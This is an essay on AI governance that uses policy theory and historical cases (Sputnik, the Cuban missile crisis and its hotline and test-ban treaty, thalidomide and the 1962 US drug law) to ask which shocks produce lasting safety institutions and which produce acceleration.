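# Which AI shocks lead to lasting safety institutions and which lead to acceleration

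## How sudden events change policy, and what counts as a lasting safety institution

Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, and political scientists call the process that determines which ones get official attention agenda setting. A sudden event can push a technology up the list, but the response varies widely. The United States began to race after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in less than a year, and by 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled, according to the forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Both events frightened people, and it is not obvious why the first led to acceleration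 and the second to inspections.

The puzzle matters for AI because some people who work on AI policy expect progress to depend on such an event. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis might make them possible. They concede that past crises have not reliably produced good governance. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by writers who want to halt frontier AI development, is more pessimistic and treats it as quite plausible that no warning will ever bring an adequate response.

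A shock is a sudden event that makes many policymakers change their minds at the same time about what a technology can do or what harm it can cause. A capability shock, such as Sputnik, reveals a new technical ability without damaging anything. In a harm shock, people are hurt or property is damaged. A near miss does little damage but shows that much worse was possible. People in AI safety also use the term "warning shot" for an event, whether a harm or a new capability, that makes an extreme future risk credible.

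### What makes an event focus attention

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His potential focusing event has five properties:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm later.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
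- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether a given event will substantially affect the political agenda. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, a later book by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, including Birkland, repeats the definition and makes this point.

A product launch meets only some of the criteria on the list. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. The launch was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time. But it did no evident harm that day, no town or trade could identify itself as the victim, and people went on to disagree about whether it revealed worse harms to come. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, also reserves the term "focusing event"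 for events outside the control of the major actors in a field, who must not be able to gain an advantage by planning them, as organisers do with a protest rally. A product launch is hard to fit within that definition because the company picks the date.

Scholars and commentators often describe capability shocks as focusing events or warning shots. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. An essay in the newsletter The Option Space on when warning shots have led to international agreements also counts capability demonstrations, with ChatGPT as an arguable example. This looser usage obscures a difference that matters for whether a shock leads to safety institutions or acceleration. In Birkland's account, an event gains attention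 because people can plainly argue that it reveals something bad. A capability shock does not by itself support that argument. One legislator may see a danger in the same chatbot that another sees as a market, or as a weapon that a rival might get first.

### Problems, proposals and politics

Policy change takes more than attention. The most influential account of what else it takes is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews with health and transport policymakers in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarizes it clearly. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another.

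In the problem stream, officials' attention shifts abruptly from issue to issue. They take seriously only a fraction of the problems they could worry about, and even a major event may not hold their attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The policy stream moves much more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists pass proposals around for years, trimming them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

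A solution usually has to exist before the problem arrives, because attention will have moved on by the time anybody could design one from scratch. Kingdon describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Researchers call these people policy entrepreneurs, and Petridou and colleagues say that one requirement for their success is having their preferred solution available before they draw attention to the problem.

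For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, but the commission that would investigate the attacks did not begin until more than a year after them. Birkland notes that many of the law's provisions, perhaps most, had been on the political right's wish list for years.

In this theory, the waiting proposal can be a plan for a bigger research budget just as easily as a safety measure such as a licensing bill. In AI, the people with the most resources to prepare proposals work for the companies. Signé (2026), in the Brookings Institution review *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, cites research that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", active in all three streams through their lobbying, research funding and control of digital infrastructure. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, read 63 US federal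 strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or indicators that stressed social and ethical concerns. In a later study, which Signé summarises, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what Congress attended to when the public was discussing the economics of AI, but not when it was discussing the ethics.

Signé also distinguishes two windows for policy change. In the first, an event may get a problem and a proposal onto the agenda. In the second, the proposal goes through another round of bargaining, where vetoes, party strength and coalition-building determine whether it becomes policy. A burst of hearings and draft bills after a shock is therefore weak evidence that policy will follow.

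### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's scheme explains why policy changes better than why it mostly stays the same. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain this stability with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology. As Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, the theory starts from the fact that senior politicians can handle only a few issues at once, so specialists handle the rest out of sight. In many fields, a small circle of officials and interest groups builds a policy monopoly, controlling both who gets a say and the "policy image", the accepted way of understanding the subject. If the image is technical and dull, outsiders stay away, and policy changes by small steps for decades. When outsiders do get in, they bring a different image and take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of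 government. Each new venue draws in more people, and policy then changes quickly and substantially.

Bursts of attention changed American nuclear power policy twice, in opposite directions. After the Second World War, enthusiasm for cheap, modern electricity led the government to give control of nuclear power to institutions that promoted it: the Atomic Energy Commission, friendly congressional committees and the industry's own experts. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and worried nuclear scientists forced the subject into licensing hearings and then into Congress, and criticism replaced enthusiasm. Baumgartner and Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option was for all practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, so a famous shock can get credit for a shift that was already far along.

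Public attention can therefore lead governments to promote a technology or to restrain it. Excitement and fear can both break a stalemate, but they leave different institutions behind, and these tend to last. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem moves from alarmed discovery to a realisation of what a remedy would cost, and then to boredom. Baumgartner and Jones found that organisations founded at the peak of interest do not "fade away" with it, whether they promote a technology or restrain it. By Cairney's account, the costs of nuclear power took about twenty years to become clear, and by then the programme was hard to reverse.

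### Birkland's second thoughts

Birkland's early model was simpler. An event does damage, officials examine the causes and learn what the real problem was, and then they act on it. In the 2019 paper, a conference draft marked as work in progress, Birkland calls that theory "rather mechanistic" and "at best incomplete".

He returns to September 11, this time as an aviation security problem. The hijackers carried blades and sprays past airport screening and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Policymakers dealt with both weaknesses, but the attacks also reopened almost every other question in aviation security, most of them old ones. If the lessons of disasters were plain, policymakers would have concentrated on screening and doors. Political leaders mainly presented the attacks as an assault on America and hardly at all as a failure of airport security. The response to school shootings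 was similar. After the Columbine massacre of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and much else. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security because it could legislate those.

More information about an event does not necessarily make it less ambiguous. Birkland suggests that clarity might sometimes hinder policy change, because compromise needs some vagueness and defenders of the status quo may resist harder when the cause is beyond doubt. He has not tested this idea, but if he is right, even an AI accident with an unmistakable cause might not settle the argument.

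The model still supports a more modest claim, that events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends. But they need what Kingdon called an accompaniment, and they may change nothing. According to Birkland's 1997 book, outrage over the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the public could see no damage, and the industry was able to tell Congress that its safety systems had worked. Opponents of change also benefit from delay, because advocates must quickly make many proposals while the policy window is open, whereas opponents can stall until people start to consider the costs.

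### What counts as an outcome

Comparing cases requires a fixed definition of a safety institution. Here it means a law, regulator, inspection body, treaty or industry body whose ongoing task is to reduce the technology's dangers. Because the task must be ongoing, a commission of inquiry that reports and disbands does not qualify. Neither does a summit declaration or a chief executive's promise, though any of these may lead to something that does.

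An institution is lasting if it is still in force and in use after public attention has faded and the government has changed. This excludes statutes that nobody enforces and agencies that have so far operated only under the party that founded them. The definition requires a change of government because many institutions end at that point. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62% of the US federal agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the primary causes.

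Most AI institutions are too young for that test. Four signs can stand in for it.

The first is a binding legal basis. Research summarised in Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) has found that repealing a law is a fundamentally different process from passing one, and that reversal becomes harder once a law is on the books. An executive instruction or a voluntary agreement lacks that protection. Legal design also determines how much control a new president has over an agency. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) studied the durability of agencies that Congress had insulated from presidential control, and warned that if those were the agencies that persisted, presidents could lose their ability to manage the executive branch.

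Having its own staff and budget is another sign that an institution will last, and the size of both matters. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute. Wilkinson and colleagues call this a significant investment but say it is less than major laboratories spend in a week. A further sign is the power to demand documents, enter premises, impose fines or stop a release. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that AI regulators mostly rely on voluntary reporting or access, and a company can stop cooperating when competition tightens.

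The last sign is a set of supporters who would lose something if the institution disappeared. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows American reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading and other fields after they passed, and argues that the reforms that last break up the old alliance around a policy and rearrange the politics. For a young institution, having such supporters is probably the most telling of the four signs, because a hostile majority can repeal its statute, cut its budget and remove its powers, and will hesitate only if somebody with influence objects.

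Acceleration, the other outcome, means responding to the shock with more money for the technology, fewer constraints on it or an explicit race to develop it. It is hard to show that the shock caused such a change. Spending on AI was already climbing steeply, and industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, so a rise after an event is weak evidence that the event caused it. Better evidence is a decision whose makers cite the event, or a visible break in the trend.

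A single shock can produce safety institutions, acceleration, both or neither, so each case needs a separate score for each outcome. A serious AI-assisted cyberattack, for instance, could lead to new duties for developers and also to a rush to buy AI for defence. The LessWrong post describes the rush as the more likely reaction. It quotes the AI company Anthropic, which defended continued development after criminals and spies had misused AI systems, arguing that the same abilities are crucial for cyber defence.

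### Six features to check

The first of three features of the event itself is attributability, which is how clearly and quickly people can trace the cause to a particular system, firm or state. Sometimes they can't trace it at all. The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of that. People can also blame the wrong party, and what they believe about the cause matters more for politics than the actual cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that if armed police robots caused an outcry, people might blame the manufacturer and the police department but not the developers of the AI.

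An incident's visible harm is separate from its technical seriousness. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals held to ransom the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

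A shock from abroad may well push countries toward either agreement or competition. The Option Space essay finds that damage that crosses borders helps produce international agreements because several countries share the stakes. A rival's new capability seems to have the opposite effect. The LessWrong post predicts that if a rival matched American military AI, the United States would want to lead even more, and that after an attack by an adversary, people would be angry at the adversary rather than the technology.

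The remaining features describe the conditions when the event happens: whether a proposal is ready, whether an existing body can act, and where the industry's interests lie. All three favoured the treaty that protects the ozone layer. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a negotiating framework, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases that damage ozone, which turned a leading opponent of regulation into a supporter. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic that crises accelerate the use of existing mandates and forums but rarely create them from nothing.

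About a dozen cases are too few to draw fine distinctions among six features. The features also tend to occur together, because a field with an established regulator usually has draft rules ready as well. Hindsight makes some features look more predictive than they are. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find an earlier version of the idea, so the fair test is whether a worked-out proposal with active backers existed before the shock.

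The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Sputnik and Three Mile Island partly because something followed them, so a list of famous shocks will make shocks look more powerful than they are. Birkland writes that scholars in his own field, the study of focusing events, look at policy areas where disasters keep happening and may in effect be choosing their cases by the result. He can also judge how focal an event was only after watching its effects, for which his early work allowed two years. Statistical studies that cover many disasters, including forgotten ones, partly correct for this. AI and robotics have forgotten shocks too. Police forces used drones to drop tear gas on crowds in 2018 and again in 2024, and the LessWrong post found regional outrage but no lasting response.

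## Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis

The Soviet Union shocked the United States twice in five years. In October 1957 it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and the Americans responded by creating new agencies, spending more money and racing the Soviets. In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war, and within a year they had set up a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Because the rival was the same both times, comparing the two cases helps test the idea that a shock from abroad leads to racing.

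### From calm to a new space agency

Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter inside, was not a complete surprise. The Soviet and American governments had both promised to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The American project, Vanguard, used a new navy rocket that would not be ready before 1958. President Eisenhower had kept Vanguard separate from the missile programmes so that scientists could share the data and the work would not slow down the missiles. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 history from Cornell University Press, in September 1956 an army rocket flew high enough to launch a satellite, but its designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to put one in the nose cone.

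Eisenhower tried to calm the public. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (American Presidency Project, 1957), he had approved $22 million for the American satellite in 1955, then $66 million, then $110 million, and nobody had ever asked for money to go faster. He also had reasons for calm that he couldn't give in public. U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviets were still testing their long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. Sputnik had also passed over other countries without protest, which set a useful precedent for the spy satellite the US Air Force was developing.

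The rocket worried people more than the satellite did, because a rocket that could reach orbit could presumably carry a warhead to the United States. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed more than half a ton and carried a dog. Four days later Eisenhower went on television and appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. On 6 December, in front of invited press, the Vanguard rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The army, which by then had permission to try, put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958.

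The new institutions followed quickly:

- On 7 February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which took charge of military space projects.
- On 2 April Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency. He signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and it opened on 1 October with a budget of about $340 million.
- On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and language teaching and for student loans. The administration had proposed spending $1.6 billion over four years.

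Eisenhower first wanted to leave all space work with the military. Referring to an army missile, he told Republican leaders, "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon." Killian and his committee of scientists persuaded him to support a civilian agency, NASA. That put some limit on military control of space, but nobody gave NASA or ARPA the job of making rockets or missiles less dangerous. Both agencies still exist, and ARPA, now called DARPA, has a 2026 budget of $4.3 billion.

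### Old plans with a new argument

It is not clear how frightened ordinary Americans were. Launius writes in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* that "hysteria" is the only word that begins to capture the mood. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, discussed in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, argues that most people did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. The polling supports Mieczkowski's view. In a survey by Claude Robinson, 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40% dismissed it without serious thought, and 80% believed that the United States was at least level with the Soviets or would soon catch up. Robinson collected some of his data after the first American satellite reached orbit, which may have calmed people. Still, much of the pressure on Eisenhower seems to have come from people with something to gain.

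Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had a political reason to take up the space issue after Sputnik. In the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview (1992)*, his aide George Reedy recalled that Charles Brewton, a former assistant to another Democratic senator, came to Texas and told him the issue could "clobber the Republicans", lead to tremendous advances and make Johnson president. Reedy sent Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. Johnson opened hearings on 25 November, and 73 witnesses testified. He may well have been sincerely concerned too, since another aide recalled, according to NASA's official history, that Johnson started planning an investigation on the night of the launch.

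The armed services had their own demands. Von Braun was showing the incoming defence secretary around an army arsenal on the day Sputnik went up, and promised him a satellite in sixty days. Scientists wanted more money and influence. The physicist Isidor Rabi suggested a presidential science adviser at a meeting that officials had scheduled before the launch.

The education law is the clearest example of what Kingdon described, a solution waiting for a problem. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, gave his account in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). For years the Senate had passed bills to give federal money to schools, but they failed in the House of Representatives, where opponents raised fears of communism, racial integration and aid to Catholic schools. After Sputnik, McClure wrote a memorandum to his chairman,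 Lister Hill, and had it placed on top of the papers awaiting Hill's return from Europe. The staff then asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed, and had a bill ready by January. McClure thought the law's name was "God-awful", but he chose it because nobody could attack a defence measure.

Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had also decided before Sputnik to promote mathematics and science teaching, because a bill for new classrooms had no chance of passing. Folsom and McClure were both describing their own achievements in hindsight, but their accounts are consistent. Sputnik gave people who already wanted federal aid to education a way around the opposition.

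The law also required people who received its money to take a loyalty oath. McClure says a Republican staff member suggested adding it to impress Senator Barry Goldwater. Birkland's early model of how officials learn from events does not account for such an addition.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also helped create a false belief that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, or soon would. Americans called this supposed Soviet lead the missile gap.

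Much of the alarm came from a committee that had begun work before the launch. In April 1957 Eisenhower had asked the Gaither Committee to assess a proposal for fallout shelters. In its report, which reached the National Security Council in November, the committee went well beyond shelters and recommended raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and spending an extra $3–5 billion a year on its most important measures. It warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack by 1959. The report was secret, but it leaked within weeks.

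Intelligence estimates then climbed. In December 1957 analysts predicted that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After he took office, new satellite photographs showed no sign of the missiles, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to no more than 25, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

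The CIA's internal paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) argues that these estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, had called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles before any of these estimates came out.

Everyone knew at once who had launched Sputnik, but that did not stop people from misjudging what the launch meant. The Soviet rocket was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make light instruments, and their guidance was worse than the Americans'. The best evidence against the missile gap came from U-2 flights that Eisenhower would not reveal, so he could only ask people to trust him.

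### How much spending was already planned

A lot of the acceleration had started before October 1957. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts American spending on missiles at $3 million in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957. Spending on the American satellite was also growing, and Eisenhower's security council discussed it in May 1957 because its cost had risen again, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957).

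The new money in the first year was modest by comparison. Sputnik, the Gaither report and the talk of a missile gap together added about $2 billion, or around 5%, to a defence budget of about $38 billion. Eisenhower thought even that was unnecessary. NASA was largely the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had existed since 1915, under a new name. The committee supplied 8,000 of NASA's first 8,240 staff, and Eisenhower moved existing space projects and their funds into the agency on the day it opened.

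By 1966 NASA was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, according to the magazine Distillations. That was about seventeen times its first budget, and most of it went on getting people to the Moon. Kennedy chose that goal in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. Sputnik contributed, because without it there might have been no civilian agency to run the programme, but it makes little sense to count the whole Moon programme as a response to a satellite launched three and a half years before Kennedy's decision.

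Sputnik seems to have added a few billion dollars in spending, produced two lasting agencies and got an education law passed despite opposition. It sped up a competition that both governments had already entered.

### The near miss over Cuba

By 1962 there was a real missile gap in America's favour. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later counted about 5,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. Historians usually list this imbalance, along with a wish to protect Fidel Castro's government, among the reasons the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. If they are right, the American build-up after Sputnik helped cause the second shock.

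A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba. The worst day was 27 October, when a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

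Hardly anyone had died in the missile crisis, but both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control of events. They had also found that their governments had no quick way to talk, a specific fault that engineers could fix. Messages went through embassies, where people had to encode, send, decode and translate them. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and a tougher one arrived before Kennedy had answered it. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over Radio Moscow to save time.

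The two governments agreed to set up the hotline on 20 June 1963, and it went into service on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. The strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had both argued for a direct line before the crisis, and American diplomats had included rapid communication between governments in a disarmament proposal in April 1962. Leaders used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and the two countries have since modernised it several times.

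The hotline was cheap, and neither side had to give up a weapon. That probably explains why they could agree on it so fast.

### A treaty that was already drafted

The Limited Test Ban Treaty took much more preparation. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and a month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth, which made testing a health problem even for people who had no interest in nuclear strategy.

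The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in October 1958. Sputnik played a small part. The scientists Eisenhower brought into the White House after the launch advised him that monitors could police a ban well enough to make it worth negotiating. Their advice countered that of the weapons laboratories, which wanted to keep testing. The three countries stopped testing during the talks, until the Soviets resumed in September 1961.

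Inspection was the main obstacle to a complete test ban. Other countries could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they could not then always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, and the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. One solution was to exclude underground tests from the ban. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis began, the American and British delegations in Geneva presented a full draft of a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviets rejected it.

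The deadlock over a test ban continued for months after the crisis. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev backed down, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a test ban. In December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks stalled again in the spring. In June 1963 Kennedy announced a new round of talks in Moscow, and in July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days. The American, British and Soviet governments signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

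The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to agree to a test ban. The Soviets had turned down nearly the same treaty in August 1962, and both leaders linked the test ban to the crisis in their letters. The crisis had almost no effect on the treaty's terms, since the text had been proposed the year before. There were also other reasons to sign. Parents were worried about fallout, both sides had just finished large series of tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington.

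### What the treaty left alone

The treaty reduced radioactive fallout by moving the three signatories' tests underground, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

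The stockpiles also kept growing. The Soviet Union had a few thousand warheads in 1962 and around 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Some of that growth was a response to Cuba, because many Soviet officials concluded that American superiority had forced Khrushchev to retreat and did not want it to happen again. It is hard to say how much, since the Soviet Union was already developing the missiles it deployed later in the 1960s.

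The missile crisis therefore led to both outcomes. It produced two safety institutions that have outlived the Soviet Union and helped prepare the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreement limiting strategic arms in 1972. It also gave the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, a reason to speed up its nuclear buildup.

### Falling behind and sharing a danger

Officials' beliefs about what would make them safe explain the American government's different reactions to Sputnik and the missile crisis better than foreign origin does, since both shocks came from abroad. After Sputnik, officials feared falling behind, and the obvious response was to speed up. In October 1962 the United States was far ahead, but its lead had not kept it out of danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev needed each other's cooperation, because more missiles would not have stopped a pilot from losing his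 way or made Khrushchev's letter arrive sooner.

That distinction matters for AI, where commentators often call a rival country's breakthrough a "Sputnik moment". But these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Sputnik was a capability shock, while Cuba was a near miss. The proposals already prepared in Washington in 1957 were mostly for rockets, research and schools, whereas by 1962 diplomats had spent four years on a test ban. If someone had drafted a workable missile treaty before Sputnik, the response might have been less one-sided.

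People can also see the same event either way. Long-range missiles threatened everybody, and in January 1958 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes and stop testing missiles that passed through it. The Soviets also wanted to discuss American bases overseas, and the two sides reached no agreement. Khrushchev and his generals went through the same crisis as Kennedy in 1962, and they responded with both a treaty and a bigger missile programme.

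## Thalidomide and the American drug law of 1962

On 10 October 1962, President Kennedy signed a law that still shapes how new medicines reach American patients. Congress passed it in response to thalidomide, a German sedative that had injured thousands of babies in other countries but very few in the United States, where a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. The law's main new requirement was that manufacturers show a drug is effective before selling it, which had little to do with the injuries thalidomide had caused.

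### The drug and the reviewer

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1956. It seemed much safer than older sedatives, which were dangerous in overdose, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to the medical review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, it was on sale in 46 countries, and its sellers advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced a wave of rare birth defects to the drug. The children had missing or very short limbs, and some had hands growing directly from their shoulders. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, but nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in stillbirth.

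The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency about a month earlier. The law then let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected within that time because the evidence looked to her more like testimonials than research and included nothing on the effects of long-term use. Early in 1961 she read a report in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She had done wartime research on drugs that cross the placenta, and she now asked Merrell for proof that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors, but they supported her, and the company withdrew the application in March 1962.

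Thousands of Americans took the drug anyway, because companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing. Merrell sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected births in the country. About ten resulted from Merrell's supposed trial, and in the other seven cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

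### A bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had opened hearings on the drug industry's prices in late 1959. Prednisolone, an arthritis drug, cost 1.6 cents a tablet to make and almost 30 cents to buy. Kefauver wanted to weaken drug patents so that more companies would compete.

The question of whether drugs worked came up almost by accident, when a former drug company executive describing misleading advertisements added that some of the products did nothing at all. Kefauver later asked the FDA's commissioner what he wanted in a bill, and the agency recommended making companies prove that their drugs were effective. Winton Rankin, a senior FDA official, recalled the episode in the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Winton Rankin* (1974). Some of the agency's own doctors had opposed this requirement because they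 doubted that a government body could judge whether a drug worked. Rankin and his colleagues helped Kefauver out of courtesy and "didn't have the foggiest idea" that his law would get through Congress.

Kefauver introduced his main bill in April 1961, when the Kennedy administration was busy with schools and health insurance for the elderly. Wilbur Cohen, who managed legislation for the federal health department, said in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the patent question was "problem number 37" at the time. By April 1962 the subcommittee had removed most of the bill's patent clauses.

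In June the bill got weaker still. The chairman of the full committee, James Eastland, would not advance it while the drug industry and its Republican allies objected. So, without Kefauver, Cohen and an assistant negotiated with a Republican staff member and Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug companies. The talks produced twelve amendments, which Cohen's interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, thought had "sort of gutted the bill". Kefauver found out when a Republican senator presented them, and he went to the Senate floor to denounce the "secret meeting" of 8 June. Cohen did not regret the talks, because Kefauver "didn't have the votes". Later that month the health department disowned the amendments before a House committee. The session was running out, and people in Washington expected the bill to die.

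### The story reaches the front page

The facts about thalidomide had been available for months. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had seen injured babies in Europe. In April 1962 she described them to Kelsey and another FDA doctor, and then told Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press carried reports, but the story did not spread further.

Then Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's part in the story to the Washington Post. Its front-page article of 15 July, by Morton Mintz, had the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", as the news site Capital & Main recounts. Other newspapers quickly took it up. Nobody in Washington controlled the injuries, which fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but Kefauver and his staff had a bill to pass and chose when most Americans would hear about them.

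On 1 August Kennedy sent the Senate seven amendments that made the bill stricter again. He also warned at a press conference that Americans might still have the drug in their medicine cabinets. Both houses passed the bill unanimously. Kefauver lost a last attempt to address drug prices, according to the newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*. The final law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, contained very little of what he had originally sought.

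Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Rankin thought the investigation mattered too. He said a law this complicated normally took five to ten years to pass, and that without Kefauver's hearings Congress might have passed a weaker one towards the end of the decade. This is one official's guess, but it plausibly explains how the two causes worked together.

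### A remedy for another problem

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and Kelsey used that rule to stop thalidomide. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement to show, with well-controlled clinical studies, that a drug worked. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this requirement would probably not have kept it off the market. Rankin said in his National Library of Medicine interview that the episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all", yet he had no doubt that it got the efficacy clause passed.

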